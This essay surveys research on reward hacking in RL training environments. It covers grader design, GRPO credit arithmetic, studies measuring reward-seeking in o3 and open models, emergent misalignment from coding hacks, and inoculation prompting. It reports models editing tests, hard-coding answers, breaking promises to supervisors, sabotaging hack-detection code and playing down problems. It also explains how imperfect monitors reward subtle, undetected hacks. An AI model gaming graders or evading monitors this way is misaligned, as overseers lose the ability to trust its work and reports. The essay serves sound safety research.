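People who build environments know about reward hacking. The 18 people whom Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named robustness to it as the most important mark of quality. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". The interviewees thought models had become better behaved over the previous year, but still considered reward hacking the top concern. They also said that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks, and that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

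Mechanize's recent writing is much more direct about cheating than its forecast was. Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu criticize tasks whose solutions, or even grader code, are in the project's public history, and graders that a model can satisfy without solving the problem. According to the guide for applicants, one engineer usually spends about a week on each task. Coming up with an idea and a first version of the grader is the easy part, and most of the effort goes into making the grader robust, fair and consistent.

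GBA Eval, Mechanize's Game Boy Advance test, shows what careful grader design can achieve. The console has no clock or other source of randomness, so the same button presses at the same moments always produce the same game. Mechanize recorded button presses that play through parts of real games. The grader feeds each recording to the model's emulator and to Mesen2, an established emulator used as the reference, and compares the picture on every frame. At roughly 60 frames a second, ten minutes of play gives about 36,000 comparisons. Epoch AI notes that the grader also compares sound and runs programs that exercise the hardware directly, though the gameplay recordings count most towards the score.

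It would be hard to pass this test with a lookup table as long as the recordings stay hidden. But the grader checks only the games and button presses that Mechanize chose, and a model could reproduce memorized code from the many emulators already online. The reference is also another emulator, Mesen2, rather than the console itself, so a more accurate emulator would lose marks wherever Mesen2 is wrong.

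Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu offer GBA Eval as a reply to critics who think high-quality tasks are too expensive or difficult to build. It shows that one such task can be built, for a machine that is unusually easy to grade. They left out the few games whose cartridges contain extra sensors. Websites and professional software, which the essay also proposes having models copy, often depend on clocks, networks and other people's servers. A builder would have to simulate or freeze all of these before comparing output frame by frame.

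If each task takes a week to build, 200 engineers could build 10,000 in a year, which a large lab could easily afford. Building the essay's full 10,000 years of task-time as 40-hour tasks would take 44,000 engineers one year, as much human labour as doing the tasks. Month-long tasks would cut this to about 11,000 engineers if they took no longer to build, but Mechanize expects more complex tasks to need whole teams. If labs need only a tenth of the task-time, as Anthropic's computing figures suggest they might, 4,400 engineers could build it in a year from 40-hour tasks, which would be a large but not absurd industry.

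Reaching the essay's numbers would therefore mean handing much of the grading work to AI, and Mechanize already automates parts of it. Rajan tested this approach by having a model write extra tests for 11 weak tasks. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the correct solution. In an earlier run, an AI judge had approved several similarly faulty tests, including one that passed only if a function did the opposite of its job. Running every new test on the correct solution caught these errors. By its own measure, the procedure repaired 9 of the 11 tasks, for $3.60 in model fees.

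Replication tasks suit this check well because the original program is always available to run. ProgramBench has nearly 249,000 tests, about four fifths of them written by AI agents, and excludes any test that the original didn't reliably pass. In a sample of 100 tasks, the tests ran a median of 86% of the original's lines of code. But a test can run a line without trying every case the line handles, and checking the tests against the original can't reveal inputs missing from the tests.

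## Does training on more environments make models more prone to cheat?

With thousands of environments, some graders will accept wrong answers. The harm depends on how strongly training reinforces a hack once it appears in a rollout, and on whether the hacking carries over to other tasks.

### How one exploit becomes a habit

GRPO, the RL method DeepSeek used for R1, calculates each rollout's credit by subtracting the group's average score from the rollout's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The credit determines how strongly the update favours or discourages the rollout.

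Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a hard task. None solves it, but one edits the tests and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 1/64 and the standard deviation is √63/64, so the cheating attempt gets a credit of √63, or about +7.9, and each of the others gets about −0.13. In general, if a fraction *p* of the attempts score 1, each of those gets √((1 − *p*)/*p*).

| Successes out of 64 | Credit for each success |
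|---|---|
| 1 | +7.9 |
| 4 | +3.9 |
| 16 | +1.7 |
| 32 | +1.0 |
| 48 | +0.6 |

A hack therefore gets about eight times as much credit on a task where nothing else works as on one the model passes half the time. Labs deliberately include tasks the model almost always fails. A legitimate solution to one of these would also get +7.9, which is why the method is good at learning from rare successes.

Most of the difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without that step, the lone hack would get 0.98 and a success in an evenly split group would get 0.5. Implementations usually also limit how far one update can change the model, so a single hack doesn't immediately become the model's usual behavior. As the hack spreads, each hacking rollout gets less credit, but the combined credit for all hacking rollouts grows until they make up half the group.

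The update also strengthens whatever else the winning rollouts have in common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. For a trait that is visible in the model's output, the change in its average level over one training step is

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

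where *s* is how much of the trait an output shows and *ω* is the factor by which the step changes that output's probability. If 10% of outputs involve editing tests, and a step makes those outputs 1.2 times as likely, the rate rises to 12%. A trait that no output shows can't spread this way, however well it would pay.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small language model doing multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, 100 updates were enough to produce models that followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The shortcut didn't have to work every time to become a habit. (The equation tracked the change closely, but it's closer to bookkeeping than to a forecast, since calculating *ω* requires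 the model from after the step as well as before it.)

### Would variety dilute hacks or select for them?

The hopeful prediction is that training on more environments will make models less prone to cheat, because most exploits work only in particular environments. A table of stored fingerprints is useless for building a Game Boy emulator, and a trick for disabling one testing tool may not work on another. Reading a specification carefully helps across these tasks. If a lab spreads the same training budget over 1,000 environments instead of ten, an exploit that works in only one gets roughly a hundredth of the reinforcement, while a skill that works in all of them gets as much as before.

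Unfortunately, working out what the grader checks is also useful in every environment. A model is reward-seeking if it reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking by citing a well-known game-playing program that steered a boat in circles to collect points. The program was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader, so it wasn't reward-seeking. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might notice that it could hard-code the expected answers, decide that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the task properly.

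*Physics of RL* expresses the pessimistic prediction as a toy mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, it comes to dominate when training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

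Adding environments makes a model less likely to learn tricks specific to one of them only if the compute budget stays fixed. Mechanize forecasts a thousandfold increase in compute as well as more variety, so each environment could get as much training as before, and the model could still learn those tricks.

The hopeful and worried predictions can both be true. Training on more varied environments discourages tricks that work in only a few of them and favours general strategies. Those include reward-seeking, but also honest skills, such as arithmetic, that are useful in many environments. Training can favour reward-seeking over honest work only where the two score differently.

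Suppose a quarter of tasks have weak graders, roughly the rate Rajan found, and that a reward-seeking model always exploits them. If honest work passes half of all tasks, the reward-seeking model passes 62.5%. On tasks so hard that honest work passes only 3%, it passes about 27%. Repairing nine tenths of the weak graders would cut this to 5.4%, still nearly twice the honest rate. A real model wouldn't find every weakness, so these figures exaggerate the advantage, but they suggest that grader quality on the hardest tasks matters more than the number of environments.

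Perfect graders would remove this advantage, but they wouldn't train reward-seeking away, because both kinds of model would get the same scores. The outcome would then depend on which kind was more common at the start and on whether reasoning about the grader wasted effort.

### What happened during o3's training

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues measured reward-seeking at several points in a training run of OpenAI's o3. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way when the grader rewards the right thing. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

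Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented articles and papers in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They put the preferences in the training data because a capable model might recognise a statement in its prompt as a test. The "grader gap" is the percentage of the time the first copy uses the first style, minus the same percentage for the second copy. The gap is +100 percentage points if both copies always follow the grader and −100 if both always follow the user. Any general preference for one style that the copies share cancels out.

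Across 14 coding evaluations, the average grader gap trended upward during RL. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the model was becoming more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete its task without the tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

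| Point in o3's training | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late model's rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents didn't make an honest model dishonest. The model already usually broke its promise, but it would mostly keep the promise if it believed honesty was being graded.

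Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. That version's grader gap averaged 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the gap rose far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking more weakly. The measure therefore seems valid, and learning to hack appears to make models more reward-seeking in general.

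But the o3 run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these numbers don't describe the o3 that customers used. The upward trend also varied between evaluations. More importantly for Mechanize's plan, Højmark and colleagues compared different amounts of RL, not different numbers of environments. They attribute the trend to the fact that tracking the grader works across many environments, but a long run on a narrow set of tasks might have produced it too. Training copies of one model on different numbers of environments would show whether skills transfer, and comparing the copies' grader gaps would settle whether the number of environments affects cheating.

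### Open models give mixed results

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL. The effect didn't replicate. This was a course project on one family of models, and Olmo presumably had much less RL than o3, in fewer kinds of environment. The worried prediction would lead one to expect a weaker effect there, but the result also fits the possibility that something peculiar to o3's training caused the trend.

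EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Using RL to get models to hack was harder than the researchers expected, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking from one problem to another. When they used supervised fine-tuning instead, the GPT-OSS family generalised hacking much more readily. Training on the same environments could therefore dilute hacking in one model but spread it across problems in another.

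*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports less trouble. Its four environments each contained a deliberate loophole, such as a way to tamper with the reward or a task in which the model evaluated itself. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

### Can cheating on code lead to other bad behaviour?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through extra training documents. They then trained it with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's real training where those hacks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on unrelated tests. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage it 12% of the time.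 This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly more broadly.

One explanation is that the model learned from its pre-training text to associate cheating with other kinds of misconduct, so training that reinforces cheating strengthens the others too. If so, one badly built environment could do damage well beyond coding. But the researchers made sure the model knew about the hacks and could use them, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident.

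The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The models had three hacks available, including ending the program early and reporting success, and defining an object that counted as equal to whatever the test compared it with. When the prompt described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack under most training settings. When the models learned about the hacks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

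The effect on other behaviour was weaker and less consistent than Anthropic found. Among the models whose prompts described the hacks, the most misaligned one gave misaligned answers 6.4% of the time, averaged across six tests. Most of that came from a test of whether it would frame a colleague, which it did 27% of the time. One model trained on the documents reached 65% on that test. The error bars were wide. Two models became more misaligned after training on the documents, before any RL, so some of the harm may come from learning about cheating rather than practising it.

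The institute's researchers suggest that three hacks may be too few, since a model can memorise them. A wider range might force it to learn a general habit of looking for exploits, which they expect would spread further. This is like the worried prediction, but about the variety of hacks rather than tasks. There is a little evidence for memorisation. When another researcher deleted the written reasoning from one of the models' attempts and had it continue from there, all 20 samples still hacked. This looks like a reflex rather than reward-seeking, which involves working out what the grader will reward.

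### What can labs do during training?

A simple remedy is to tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompting. A hack then counts as following instructions, so reinforcing it shouldn't teach the model to defy its users. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that this reduced misalignment on other tests by 75 to 90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time in training. In the UK institute's runs, however, the prompt that asked for hacks produced the highest average misalignment. The misalignment rates were too low and the error bars too wide to refute Anthropic's result, but relying on the method without testing it on the model in question would be risky.

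Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to try inoculation. If the prompt permits a hack, a model that just follows instructions can score about as well as a reward-seeking one, so training favours reward-seeking less. Redwood Research thinks it is far from certain that models will end up motivated by performing well in training. But inoculation doesn't solve a more basic problem with replication training, which is that a model that hacks 99% of its tasks gets almost no practice at building software.

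Labs can also have a monitor look for hacks and change the reward. In the group of 64 where one rollout cheats and the rest fail, changing the cheat's score from 1 to 0 makes all the scores equal, so the model learns nothing from the task. Changing it to −1 instead moves the cheat's credit from +7.9 to −7.9. With that penalty, training would still discourage such hacks on average if the monitor caught a random 60% of them.

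Real monitors are more likely to miss subtle hacks than crude ones. Suppose two of the 64 rollouts cheat, one crudely and one subtly, and the monitor catches only the crude one. If the crude hack scores −1, the subtle one 1 and the other rollouts 0, the crude hack gets a credit of −5.7 and the subtle one +5.7. Training therefore discourages crude cheating and encourages cheating that the monitor misses. Discarding the flagged rollout instead raises the subtle hack's credit to +7.9, because it is then the only success among 63. False alarms also do harm, because penalizing the only honest solution to a hard task teaches the model to avoid that solution.

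A monitor that affects the reward is effectively part of the grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing a reward-seeking model may correct its beliefs about what gets rewarded without changing its tendency to act on them. In that case, the model would stop using the hack wherever it expected to be caught.

### Are models hacking less?

Barber and Denain's interviewees reported less hacking by early 2026, but Desai and colleagues found wide differences between models, which suggests that the improvement has been uneven. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models as routinely trying to score well by hard-coding test cases, training on test data and playing down problems in their work.

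Newer models also show signs of tracking how they are graded. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL attempts. In its report on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. Neither finding measures how often the models hacked, since a model can be aware of a grader and still complete the task without cheating.

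Meinke, who co-wrote the o3 study, thinks models now fairly generally seek reward. Better graders would produce both this and what the interviewees report, though the two may sound inconsistent. As cheating gets harder to hide, a competent reward-seeking model cheats less, because honest work becomes the best way to score well. It would behave worse again when it expected a weak grader or none. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had cheated on an evaluation, and Meinke cites an incident of this kind as behaviour that training had surely never rewarded directly.

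In replication training, then, a good score on held-out tests can show that a model built the program properly, but not how it will behave on work that nobody can check against an original. Højmark and colleagues recommend measuring reward-seeking at intervals during training, because a reward-seeking model may also do well on the honesty tests that labs run at the end.
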